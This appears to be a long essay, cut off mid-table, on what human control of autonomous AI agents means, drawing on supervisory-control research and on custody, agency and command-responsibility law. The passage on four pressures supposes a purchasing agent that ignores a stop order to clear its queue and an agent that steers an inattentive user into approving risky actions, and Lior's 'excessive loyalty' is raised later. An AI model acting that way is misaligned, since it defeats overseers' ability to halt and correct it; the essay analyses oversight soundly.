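# What it means for a human to be in control of an autonomous AI agent

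## The question, the terms and a test case

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. An agent told to "keep the office in toner" finds suppliers, compares offers, places an order and pays for it. A chatbot that answers a question about printer prices is not an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay, describes agents as software that is built around one or more AI models and can act within an environment, for instance by clicking a button on a web page for the user. Programmers already hand whole tasks to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which plan an approach, run commands and change many files on their own.

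Almost everyone who writes rules for autonomous AI systems wants people to stay in control of them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study of "meaningful human control" over military AI on 14 January 2026 (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*). According to Nordic Defence Sector, the study found broad consensus that such control is necessary, but differing views on what it means in practice.

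The disagreement extends well beyond the military. A court deciding who pays for damage may treat control as a legal position, which a company can hold even when nobody is watching the system. Diplomats negotiating over weapons want the use of force to depend on a person's judgement. Some philosophers ask whether a machine's behaviour follows human reasons, and many safety researchers ask whether the system would let people correct it or shut it down.

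### An invented case

The following case is invented. A company deploys an AI agent to buy supplies, using a model built by another firm. The agent takes 600 actions an hour. One employee supervises it and needs 30 seconds to check an action, so they can check at most 120 an hour, or one in five. At 10:00 a fault begins. An alarm sounds at 10:12, and the supervisor orders a stop, which takes effect at 10:15. By then the agent has taken 150 actions since the fault began, 30 of them after the alarm, and the company cannot reverse some of the payments.

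The supervisor could have checked 24 of the 120 actions that came before the alarm, and each of the 24 may have looked sound. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that become apparent only when many of an agent's actions are viewed together. A run of slightly excessive orders would be one example.

Was anyone in control at 10:05? Two people can agree on every fact above and still give different answers.

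### What "in control" leaves open

One difficulty is identifying the controller. The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The employee is its supervisor, the person assigned to watch it and intervene. The firm that built the model shaped how the agent tends to behave, long before the company or the employee used it. Control can also be indirect. tsvibt (2022), writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses "transmission" for cases where X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The company might control the agent in this way through the supervisor, provided the supervisor does control the agent. The user directing an agent may also not be human, since one AI agent can be the user of another.

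People can also control different things: a single action, the agent's conduct over time, or an outcome. The supervisor who checks an order and blocks it has controlled one action. A manager who caps the monthly budget has some control over all of the agent's conduct, even without seeing a single order. Neither thereby controls the outcome, such as whether the warehouse has the right parts, because that also depends on suppliers and the weather.

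Oversight can also happen at different times. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found four kinds of oversight work: setting boundaries before delegating a task, planning jointly with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the results afterwards. Reviewing the purchasing agent's work can change how it behaves later, but cannot recall payments it has already made.

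The last ambiguity is that "control" can mean a power, the exercise of that power, or a legal status. The supervisor had the power to stop the agent all morning and used it once, at 10:12, by pressing the stop button. The company was legally entitled to give the agent any lawful instruction, whether or not it gave one. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) consider a person who watches a system and deliberately leaves it alone. Where no sign-off is required, this watching has no causal effect on what the system produces. They argue that it still matters because the person would have prevented a defective result.

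In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general definition of control as a power: A controls B if and only if the relation between them lets A drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card made with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, splits this into two requirements, that A has intentions about B's state or behaviour and that A can carry them out. The card takes a third requirement, knowledge, from the ethicist Deane Baker. Someone who doesn't know that a device has an off switch does not control it, though a better-informed person in the same position might. According to the card, control need not be absolute, but it can be too limited to count as meaningful. For example, a dial that sets whether something steers left or right, but not how far, gives only "bare control".

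Dennett's definition requires that a controller be able to put the agent into *whichever* of its normal states the controller wants, and a stop button can produce only one of them. A supervisor who can stop the purchasing agent but cannot make it switch suppliers or halve an order has only a small part of the control the definition describes. (Under a related principle in cybernetics, requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones.) The definition also sets no time limit for reaching the wanted state. Between 10:12 and 10:15, the supervisor wanted the agent stopped and had done everything needed to stop it, but the agent kept buying.

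### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents usually describe human involvement with a metaphor from engineering, the control loop. In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to machinery, and the sensors detect the effects. A human *in* the loop is a necessary part of the process. For example, the agent proposes an order, and nothing happens until a person approves it. A human *on* the loop watches a process that runs by itself and can step in. A human *over* the loop has power over the system's goals and constraints, such as a list of approved suppliers or a spending cap, and need not be watching when the system acts.

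Baum and Laux think the spatial terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" hide a causal difference. They call the human in the loop a gate, because the process yields no output without that person's contribution, and the human on the loop a switch, because that person can redirect a process that would otherwise carry on. They point to a well-known scale of automation on which, at level five, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the human has, although the scale presents it as one more step up, because at level six the computer goes ahead if the human does nothing.

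In the invented case, the supervisor's position is on the loop. Requiring the supervisor to approve every action would cut the agent from 600 actions an hour to 120. Few people building agents require this. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the repeating work cycles that programmers set up for coding agents, found that 36 per cent of them included human approval, concentrated where an action was destructive, financial, external or in a live system. One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though the driver may have adjusted the braking thresholds beforehand.

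Writers use these terms inconsistently, which Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) complain in *Preposition Salad* leaves it unclear what kind of oversight they intend. Baum and Laux, for instance, class setting limits in advance as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, while others call this being over the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the metaphor for most decision systems. A colleague who keeps you in the loop keeps you informed and normally expects you to do nothing, whereas an engineer's control loop exists to change what the machine does. They argue that people who speak of a "human in the loop" shift from one meaning to the other, which makes systems seem safe even when the human has no evident effect.

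Some of Wilson and colleagues' argument applies less to agents. They object that in an ordinary decision system, such as one that ranks applicants, the outcome does not routinely flow back to where the information came from, so there is no loop for a human to be in. An agent that reads the result of one action before choosing the next does run a loop. However, a person can still be informed without being in control, even when the agent must wait for their approval. Someone who clicks "approve" on every order without judging any of them is in the loop, but by Baum and Laux's definition is not overseeing anything.

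### What a supervisor does

The loop terms give a position. For the work that goes with it, most writers on agents turn to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied people in charge of aircraft, power plants and industrial robots. In supervisory control, a person sets up and occasionally adjusts a computer that itself senses and acts on the process. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions:

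1. Plan: decide what the computer is to do, including subgoals, and when to shut it down.
2. Teach (the 1984 report has "instruct"): put the plan into the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments while it continues.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic operation to end a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan better.

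In this cycle, monitoring and adjusting affect each other within moments, intervening leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning affects planning later still. Sheridan's list has varied over the years, and a later version from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has six functions, with diagnosing problems added between monitoring and intervening. The purchasing supervisor would recognise this step, because an alarm shows that something is wrong but may give little idea of what it is.

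Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that a supervisor of a complex, partly self-directing system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. Baum and colleagues go further in the case of AI agents. They divide supervision into planning and teaching before the agent acts, monitoring and intervening while it acts, and learning afterwards, and they consider monitoring the weakest part. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, while looser monitoring misses harms that build up gradually. They therefore argue that supervision must rely more on the work done before and after the agent acts.

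Observations of people at work show some of that shift. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and asked them to draw their workflows. Sheridan's five functions became seven stages, with waiting now a stage of its own: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Updating assets means turning guidance that developers keep repeating into something the agent can reuse. In each session, one developer worked on one task for about 40 minutes, which is much less demanding than supervising 600 purchases an hour.

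### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, and a system that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised. The essay sorts agents by which of five roles the user has, and the table applies these roles to purchasing.

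| User's role | Control the user keeps | Example in purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the whole workflow; the agent's suggestions take effect only on approval | The buyer chooses a supplier after the agent summarises the offers |
| Collaborator | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point | The buyer handles one contract while the agent handles the others |
| Consultant | Can comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the month's orders and asks which suppliers the buyer prefers |
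| Approver | Decides when the agent is stuck or proposes a consequential action; may set in advance what needs approval | The agent orders alone but asks before any payment above a set sum |
| Observer | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch | The agent orders and pays; the buyer can only read or shut down |

If the supervisor in the invented case can only read and stop, they are an observer. If the agent holds large payments for a signature, the supervisor is an approver for those payments. The essay acknowledges that the approver's role is weak, because people whose attention has wandered may sign whatever reaches them, and the agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important enough to ask about.

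### Four pressures

All of these schemes are easiest to apply when the machine is slow, the shift is short, and the person in charge can see how the machine works. AI agents make each of these conditions harder to meet, along with a fourth that older automation rarely tested.

Speed is the clearest example. If the purchasing agent took 6,000 actions an hour instead of 600, the supervisor could check only one in fifty, and the agent would take 300 actions instead of 30 in the three minutes between the alarm and the stop.

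An agent can also run for a long time without contact. If the original agent were left alone from 6 p.m. on Friday until 8 a.m. on Monday, it would take 37,200 actions on instructions that nobody had revisited, while prices and stock changed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that simple errors can compound over many steps if nobody intervenes. Researchers now measure how long a stretch of work agents can complete alone, and that length is growing.

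Opacity would remain a problem at any speed. The supervisor has 30 seconds to judge an order for 400 valves and may not know why the agent chose that number or that supplier. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that in layered control systems the activity at one level tends to be hidden from the others. They noted that this is efficient on an ordinary day but makes it very hard to work out the system's state once something has gone wrong.

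Resistance to correction differs from the other three, which would arise even with a perfectly obedient agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's might gradually lead an inattentive user to approve risky actions. In the invented case, the three minutes between the alarm and the stop could be ordinary technical delay, or the agent could have received the order to stop and kept clearing its queue because unfilled orders count against its goal.

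## Control as custody: the keeper of a thing or an animal

Courts had to decide who controls a thing that moves by itself long before AI agents existed. French law defines custody (*garde*) as having the use, direction and control of a thing. The custodian (*gardien*) is liable for the harm the thing causes, even if they did not steer or watch it.

### From a boiler to a stolen car

The rule comes from half a sentence in the Civil Code of 1804, now in article 1242, which makes people responsible for damage done by things in their custody. According to *Custodian's Liability* (Wagner, 2012), an encyclopedia entry on European private law, the drafters meant the phrase only to introduce the next two articles, on animals and defective buildings. For most of the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a machine had to prove that somebody was at fault.

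Steam power made that harder. In the Teffaine case of 1896, a boiler had exploded on a towboat and killed a mechanic. The lower courts blamed a faulty weld, as Vergès (2014) recounts in *Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law*, but nobody could prove that the employer was at fault. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, accepted the claim anyway by reading the half-sentence as a rule in its own right. At first the rule only presumed fault, so a defendant could avoid liability by disproving it. The court removed that defence in 1930 in Jand'heur, where a lorry had seriously injured a pedestrian.

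Since then, custodians have not been able to escape liability by proving that they took every reasonable care. In *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), the Cour de cassation required the custodian to prove that an external cause had made the damage impossible to avoid. A victim who was partly to blame usually receives reduced damages.

Once care no longer mattered, it became very important to identify the custodian. In the Franck case, decided on 2 December 1941, a thief had taken a car and run someone over. The owner still had legal title to the car, but the court held that he had lost its use, direction and control and so was no longer its custodian. Custody therefore differs from ownership, and a thief can have it. French courts still require a custodian to have all three powers, according to a report on a conference about French traffic-accident law (Brochu, 2026, *Compte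 rendu du colloque annuel du Master II Droit des assurances*).

### What the three words require

*Use* is the simplest of the three and means that the custodian makes the thing serve their own purposes. Belgium inherited the French article word for word, but its courts list "surveillance" where French courts list "use". Dubuisson (2006), in *La garde de la chose ... pour des prunes*, thinks the French wording encourages people to confuse the custodian with whoever happens to be holding the thing.

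*Direction* is the power to decide what people may do with the thing and whether to alter, repair or replace it. Ronneau (2019) explains in *La garde de la chose* that Belgian courts look for "intellectual direction", which a person can have without physically possessing the thing.

Lawyers disagree most about *control*. The French jurist Jean Carbonnier, quoted by Vermeys (2018) in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, thought that a custodian must be able to supervise and master every element of the thing, perhaps including its internal secrets, because only then could they prevent the harm. According to Dubuisson, Belgian courts require only external control, whether or not the custodian had the technical skill to find a hidden defect. Much of the dispute about AI depends on which reading one accepts.

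On either reading, custody is a power that the custodian need not be exercising when the harm occurs. Dubuisson accepts that custodians can be liable even if they had no way to avoid the accident at that moment. In France, even an infant can be a custodian.

A crane accident came before a Liège court in 2004. Two workers were in a basket hanging from the crane when a jammed cable came free and the basket fell five or six metres. The operator was at the controls, and his skill was so specialised that his employer had no real power to control his work. The court considered this irrelevant and held that the employer alone had custody, because only the employer could give orders about how the crane was used. A company whose AI agent works faster than anyone can follow is in a similar position, although the agent, unlike the crane, has no human operator.

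Courts do not always apply the idea so firmly. In a 2003 Belgian case, a man fell from his neighbour's rotten ladder while picking plums. The neighbour had let him use the ladder for ten years but was away on holiday that day. An appeal court held that the neighbour had custody of the ladder. Belgium's Cour de cassation overturned the decision, stressing the neighbour's absence.

Dubuisson objects that if custody is a power that need not be used, a holiday should not matter. He suspects that the judges wanted to be fair to an owner who clearly could not have prevented the fall. Ronneau defends the ruling on the narrower ground that the appeal court never established who was free to make decisions about the ladder that day. The judges' hesitation is understandable, because it is doubtful that someone who is liable but powerless controls anything.

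### How custody passes to someone else

French courts presume that the owner of a thing is its custodian, and an owner who denies it must prove that custody had passed to someone else. In a 2006 case, a woman got out of her car to open her garage door, and the car moved and injured her. She was no longer the driver, but she could not show that she had lost custody.

Handing a thing over may transfer custody of it, depending on what control the owner keeps. *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a French university course by Delebecque, states the general rule that owners who let others use a thing keep custody of it as long as they can still control how it is used. A firm that hires out a car with a driver therefore remains the car's custodian. By contrast, a tourist who hired a quad bike became its custodian, because the hire firm had only chosen the route and accompanied the trip. In 2022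 the Cour de cassation considered the case of a drunk vehicle owner who had temporarily let someone else drive while he sat in the back. It held that these facts were not enough to show that he was still the custodian.

Taking something without permission does not always transfer custody. In a 2020 case, an eleven-year-old used a gun without its owners' knowledge. The court held that the child had not acquired direction and control of it, and that the owners could have secured the gun or blocked access to the room. On this reasoning, people can keep custody of something dangerous after someone else takes it, because they could have locked it away and did not.

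Two Belgian insurance disputes show how hard it is to predict whether a court will find custody. Both policies excluded damage to things in the insured person's custody. In the first, a 16-year-old climbed into a Ferrari without the owner's knowledge and accidentally released the handbrake, and the car ended up in a ditch. The court held that he did not have custody of the car, so the insurer had to pay. In the second, a man tried to move a contractor's crane across his own land and knocked a control with his foot, bringing the boom down on the cab. The insurer did not have to pay, because the court held that the man had custody of the crane.

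Ronneau sees real differences between the cases, since the man had deliberately taken the controls, apparently with the contractor's consent. She also thinks a wish to see the Ferrari's owner compensated may have influenced the first decision. If so, courts sometimes decide who should pay and then use the three powers to justify a finding of custody.

### Structure and behaviour

Courts normally look for a single custodian. This approach works badly when the danger lies inside the thing, where the person holding it cannot see it. A carrier can decide how to stack and move a cylinder of compressed oxygen, but can do nothing about a flaw in its wall. The Cour de cassation faced this problem in a case about an exploding oxygen cylinder, which it ruled on on 5 January 1956.

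That litigation led to a division of custody into two parts, an idea that the jurist Berthold Goldman had developed in a 1946 thesis. Meunier (2026), in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis from Liège, explains that the maker, who determines the thing's inherent properties, has custody of its structure, while the user, who decides what to do with it, has custody of its behaviour. French courts have applied the division unevenly. The Cour de cassation applied it to a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 but refused to apply it to cigarettes in 2003.

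For an AI agent, the developer of the model would have custody of the structure, because it chose the architecture, initial training data and training settings. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, would have custody of the agent's behaviour, because it connected the agent to business systems, supplied it with data and perhaps trained it further. Suppose an agent orders too many valves. The developer would be responsible if the model regularly misreads quantities, and the deployer would be responsible if it had given the agent last year's stock figures.

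Meunier finds this attractive in theory but unworkable, because when a model produces a bad result, nobody can reliably separate the effect of its original design from the effect of the data it received in use. This objection is serious in mixed cases but doesn't apply to easy ones, such as the stale stock figures.

The developer and deployer could instead share custody. Each would owe the victim full compensation, and they would divide the cost between themselves later. In 1984, for example, the French Cour de cassation treated a group of minors who had been smoking together as joint custodians of the cigarettes that started a fire. Meunier worries that the developer and deployer do not have equal power over the system. This seems a better reason to divide the cost unequally between them than to leave the victim to work out whom to sue.

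A Belgian case about a gas explosion suggests a more practical test, which is whether a party can get to the thing and work on it without someone else's permission. The energy company Electrabel owned a defective valve in a cellar but could work on it only at the occupant's request or with the occupant's permission. In 2004 Belgium's Cour de cassation accepted that the building's owner, rather than Electrabel, was the valve's custodian. By the same reasoning, a developer has probably given up custody of a model that runs on a customer's own computers, out of the developer's reach. A developer that hosts the model and can change or withdraw it at any time is more like a firm that hires out a car with a driver, which keeps custody of the car.

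### Animals that stray

Article 1243 of the Civil Code sets a separate rule for animals. The owner of an animal, or the person using it, is liable for the damage it does, whether it was in their custody or had strayed or escaped. In *Montagnier v. Leydon* (1885), the Cour de cassation explained this as a presumption of fault, which the owner or user could rebut only by proving a chance event or a fault by the victim.

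This can be reconciled with Franck, even though the owner of a runaway horse has lost control just as the owner of a stolen car has. The thief had taken over the powers that the car's owner lost, whereas nobody has taken over the direction of a runaway horse. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a company could not escape liability merely by showing that it had lost control of its agent.

Neither German nor English law makes people generally liable for things in their custody. Wagner explains that both rely on fault, with strict liability (liability without fault) for unusual dangers, and he calls the French rule an idiosyncrasy. But both make the keeper of an animal liable. Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, the *Tierhalter* (animal keeper) is strictly liable for a pet. The keeper of a domestic animal that serves their work or livelihood can avoid liability by proving that they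 took proper care. German courts identify the keeper mainly as the person who makes the decisions about the animal and bears its costs in their own interest, so a person walking a friend's dog does not become its keeper.

England's Animals Act 1971 defines an animal's keeper as anyone who owns or possesses it, or who heads a household where a child under 16 owns or possesses it. A keeper who no longer owns or possesses the animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. Liability is strict for dangerous species. For other animals, it generally depends on whether the keeper knew of the characteristic that made the animal dangerous.

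### Is software a thing?

A custodian must have custody of a thing, and software does not qualify under Belgium's new Civil Code. Article 6.16, in force since 1 January 2025, makes the custodian of a "corporeal thing" liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. Meunier traces the word "corporeal" to a parliamentary amendment, since the original bill of March 2023 referred only to "things". The amendment's sponsors said they wanted to clarify the article's scope, and Belgium's Cour de cassation had already excluded incorporeal things under the old law.

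As a result, liability can depend on what the software is installed in. The custodian of a car or surgical robot may be liable if an AI system steers it, because the car or robot is a corporeal thing. Article 6.16 does not apply if the same kind of system recommends treatments or writes text on a screen. It would be a stretch to call an office server defective because a program running on it ordered too many valves. An injured person could still argue this, since all software runs on a physical machine and Belgian law accepts that a part can make a larger thing defective.

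Quebec's Civil Code offers a stronger basis for treating software as a thing in someone's custody. Article 1465 makes the custodian of a thing liable for damage caused by its "autonomous act", unless the custodian proves that they were not at fault. Vermeys argues that AI agents are not legal persons and so must be things. He admits that lawyers have usually taken "autonomous" to mean physical movement, which fits a driverless car better than a chatbot that defames someone. But the article doesn't mention movement, and he thinks it is enough that the thing played an active part in the harm.

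The French article does not contain the word "corporeal", and French courts have interpreted "thing" broadly. They have refused to restrict it to dangerous objects or to exclude objects that a person was handling, and they have applied it to the floor of a flat. But these are all physical objects, so the decisions do not settle whether software counts as a "thing".

Unlike Belgium's rule, the EU's 2024 directive on defective products expressly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Meunier would make it the main basis for claims over AI, which would reduce the practical effect of Belgium's exclusion. But product liability falls on the manufacturer for selling something defective, regardless of who was directing it when it did harm, so a victim may receive compensation without a court deciding who was in control.

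### Can anyone direct a system that learns?

If software does count as a thing, Vermeys still doubts that anyone has custody of software that learns. Users cannot master the inner workings of a system whose code is often a trade secret. Programmers cannot master them either, because a system that learns from new data gradually goes beyond what they gave it, and they may be unable to explain its decisions. He adds that even if a Quebec court treated the user as custodian, the user could easily show that they were not at fault, since nobody expects a reasonable person to understand an artificial neural network.

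Meunier reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The developer designs and trains the system, the deployer adapts it, and the user's requests influence what it produces. On this view, each has some of the power, but no one has all three of use, direction and control. Some systems can also change their behaviour after deployment without human intervention. Meunier notes that in 1991 Belgium's Cour de cassation required a custodian's power of supervision, direction and control to be effective.

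The argument from opacity is strong only if Carbonnier was right that a custodian must master the thing's internal secrets. On the Belgian reading, not understanding a neural network is no better an excuse than not knowing that a ladder is rotten. A dog has a keeper even though it learns and its owner cannot inspect its reasons for biting someone. A company can direct an agent in the sense that matters for custody by deciding what to use it for, which accounts it may access and when to replace it. Vermeys was writing in 2018 about systems that keep learning as people use them. The worry about systems outgrowing their programming applies less to the many current agents that run on a model that stays fixed until its developer updates it.

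The division of power is a better objection, because it does not depend on anyone's understanding of the technology. A deployer that can choose the agent's tasks but cannot change the model, see its full instructions or refuse an update has less power to direct the agent than an owner has to direct a dog. Shared custody would deal with some of these cases if courts were willing to apply it to companies that have contracts with each other, as well as to teenagers with cigarettes.

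If the applicable law treats software as a thing, the company in the invented case had custody of the purchasing agent at 10:05, because it was using the agent for its own business and could decide what the agent bought and whether to keep it running. The supervisor did not have custody, because they were acting on the company's behalf. The developer might have had custody of the structure if the fault lay in the model. The alarm at 10:12 and the stop at 10:15 did not change who had custody. Custody would make the company liable for harm to outsiders, but payments it could not reverse would be its own loss.

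## Control as authority over someone who acts for you

In employment and agency law, control means the "right to control", which is the legal entitlement to tell another person how to act, whether or not anyone exercises it. The law needed a different definition from the one that fits machines because an employee understands instructions and decides how to carry them out, whereas a custodian can have full control of a boiler that understands nothing.

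### The right to say how work is done

Employers must pay for the harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). People who hire an independent contractor generally do not have to pay for the contractor's wrongs. The traditional test is who may decide how the work is done. A householder who can insist only that the roof be watertight by Friday has hired a contractor. If she may also tell the roofer which tiles to lift and how, the roofer looks more like an employee. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, refers to "control or right to control the manner and means" of the work.

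This test is harder to apply to skilled workers, because their employers often could not tell them how to do the job. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, a 1946 House of Lords case, a harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load ships. The driver negligently injured a man checking cargo. The stevedores told the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and he testified that he took no orders from anybody. The hire contract stated that he was the stevedores' employee.

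The judges nevertheless held the board liable, even though it was not exercising its own authority over the driver at the time. An employer who lends out a worker must prove that responsibility has passed to the borrower, and the board could not, because the stevedores had no authority over how the driver worked the crane. One judge remarked that the driver would be taking a risk if he defied the board, since only the board could dismiss him. According to Brightmine's report of *Mersey Docks*, the contract could not affect liability to the injured man, and the stevedores would have counted as the employer if the negligence had been in how they used the crane.

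The Court of Appeal had reached the opposite result in *Donovan v Laing, Wharton and Down Construction Syndicate Ltd* (1893). The driver had to work the crane under what Lord Esher called the "entire and absolute control" of the firm that borrowed him, so the firm that lent him was not liable for how he worked it. Lord Esher thought the lender might still have been liable if the driver had let the crane fall into disrepair. Two organisations can therefore control different parts of one person's work.

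An employer can have control over a worker even if nobody may interfere during the work. The UK Supreme Court's *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Professional Game Match Officials* (2024) concerned part-time football referees, whom the tax authority considered employees of the body that assigned them to matches. The court held that a "sufficient framework of control" is enough, even if the employer has neither the practical ability nor the legal right to intervene during the work. The referees' contractual duties, from accepting a match to submitting the report, could provide such a framework. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes the comparison with a surgeon, who can be an employee even though a hospital administrator may not interfere in an operation.

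Control was necessary for employment but not sufficient. The case went back to the tribunal that first heard it, which decided in May 2026 that the referees were self-employed, as City AM reported in *HMRC handed red card in £584,000 football referee tax lawsuit*.

### The right to change the instructions

Legal agency covers more than employment. For example, an estate agent can act for a seller without being the seller's employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that this control includes a continuing power or right to give interim instructions, which add to or change the original ones after the agent has started. The agent must interpret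 every instruction as the principal would reasonably want at the time the agent acts. This differs from the role of a trustee, who exercises judgement in place of the person who benefits.

The US Supreme Court relied on this definition in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). California's voters had approved a ban on same-sex marriage, and when the state's elected officials declined to defend it in court, the campaigners who had proposed it tried to do so as the state's agents. The court held that they were not agents, partly because they "answer to no one" and chose their own arguments. They were pursuing what the voters had approved, but nobody could redirect them. In agency law, then, you do not control someone just because they faithfully pursue your goal.

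Principals have the right to instruct their agents, but they can still be bound by deals they would have forbidden. An agent can bind its principal to outsiders through actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, or through apparent authority, which depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. A private spending limit therefore does not bind a seller who is unaware of it. DeMott describes the principal's consent as continuing to "lurk" after it is given, so that it can bind the principal to a transaction the principal no longer wants.

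### Frolic and detour

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. In *Joel v Morison*, an English case from 1834, the judge contrasted a servant who goes out of his way while on his master's business with one on "a frolic of his own". The first is now called a detour. An employer will probably be liable if a delivery driver hits a cyclist while going two streets out of the way for coffee, but probably not if the driver hits one while using the van for a weekend at the seaside. Under the US Restatement, an employee's act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

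Whether an employee is on a frolic depends mostly on whose purposes the employee is serving, so disobeying an order is not enough. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus, although his employer had expressly forbidden this. The employer was still liable, because the driver had been competing for passengers on its behalf.

### Commanders and states

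International courts have had to decide who controls armed people, often without written orders as evidence. They give more weight to actual power than to legal authority, because a militia leader may command fighters without holding any official rank, while officials may find that nobody obeys their orders.

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must prove that the accused was the perpetrators' superior, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or punish the perpetrators. The *Čelebići* case concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured detainees in 1992. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that a superior is someone with the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, whatever their formal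 position. In 1998 it convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who lacked that power over the guards. On appeal in 2001, the judges rejected the prosecution's argument that substantial influence was enough.

Different tests apply when a court must decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group it supports. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to select their targets. The court still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because that would have required proof that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the abuses took place.

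The ICTY's appeal judges considered this too strict for organised groups. In *Tadić* (1999), they had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which would make the conflict international. They held that *overall control* was enough. The state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, not just supply money and weapons, but it need not order particular operations. They reasoned that members of an organised group follow its hierarchy, so a state can control them through its leaders. For individuals and disorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or the state's later approval. In 2007 the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, although it accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international.

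These tests differ greatly in how closely someone must direct the conduct. The *Nicaragua* test requires control of the specific operation in which the violations occurred, while the *Tadić* test requires only a part in the general planning. An employer needs only the right to give directions, even if it never gave any. A commander must have the actual power to prevent or punish the crimes, but may have opposed them. (The ICTY also calls this power "effective control", although it is not the *Nicaragua* test.) Some of these differences reflect the legal consequences, since vicarious liability mainly determines who pays compensation, whereas command responsibility can lead to prison.

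### Treating an AI agent as an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that the law should treat AI systems like employees and hold their human principals strictly liable for the harm they do. She accepts that the resemblance is imperfect. Her main argument is that an AI agent is "judgment-proof" because it has no money to compensate anyone, and only the people behind it will respond to the prospect of paying. They can train and monitor it better, buy insurance, or use it less. Negligence law gives them little reason to use it less, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing however often it runs the agent. Under strict liability, the company also pays for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, so it has a reason to consider whether each additional use is worth the risk.

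Several parties could be an AI agent's principal, including its developer, owner and operator. Lior proposes that courts decide case by case, based on who was best able to monitor and guide the agent. She expects this to be the developer more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often once it is widely used. In one of her examples, a security robot runs over an infant while patrolling a shopping centre's car park. The centre is probably the principal if it chose the route and could monitor the robot remotely. If the designer also knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, both are principals, and the victim can claim full compensation from either.

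Lior does not think an AI agent can go on a frolic, because unlike a human employee, it has no life or interests outside work and serves its principal from the moment someone switches it on. She worries instead about "excessive loyalty", in which an agent takes extreme measures to complete its task. *Limpus* suggests that the principal would still be liable in that case, since employers are already liable for employees who serve them too zealously.

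A company that uses another firm's AI agent is in some ways like the stevedores in *Mersey Docks*. It tells the agent what to buy, while the developer's training largely determines how the agent reads a price list or assesses a supplier. On this analogy, the developer should be liable if the agent does its work badly, and the company should be liable if it gave bad orders. But the company usually has more authority over method than the stevedores did. It can tell the agent to get three quotes and never pay in advance, and the agent will normally comply. The more authority a company has over the agent's method, the more it resembles the employer.

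### Liability by type of interaction

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that liability should depend on how the person and the AI system were working together when the harm arose. Courts would use the log of prompts, actions and approvals to classify the step that caused the harm, rather than the whole incident. The framework has three categories, and the second has two forms.

| Interaction | Who decides what | Legal model | Who would usually be liable |
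|---|---|---|---|
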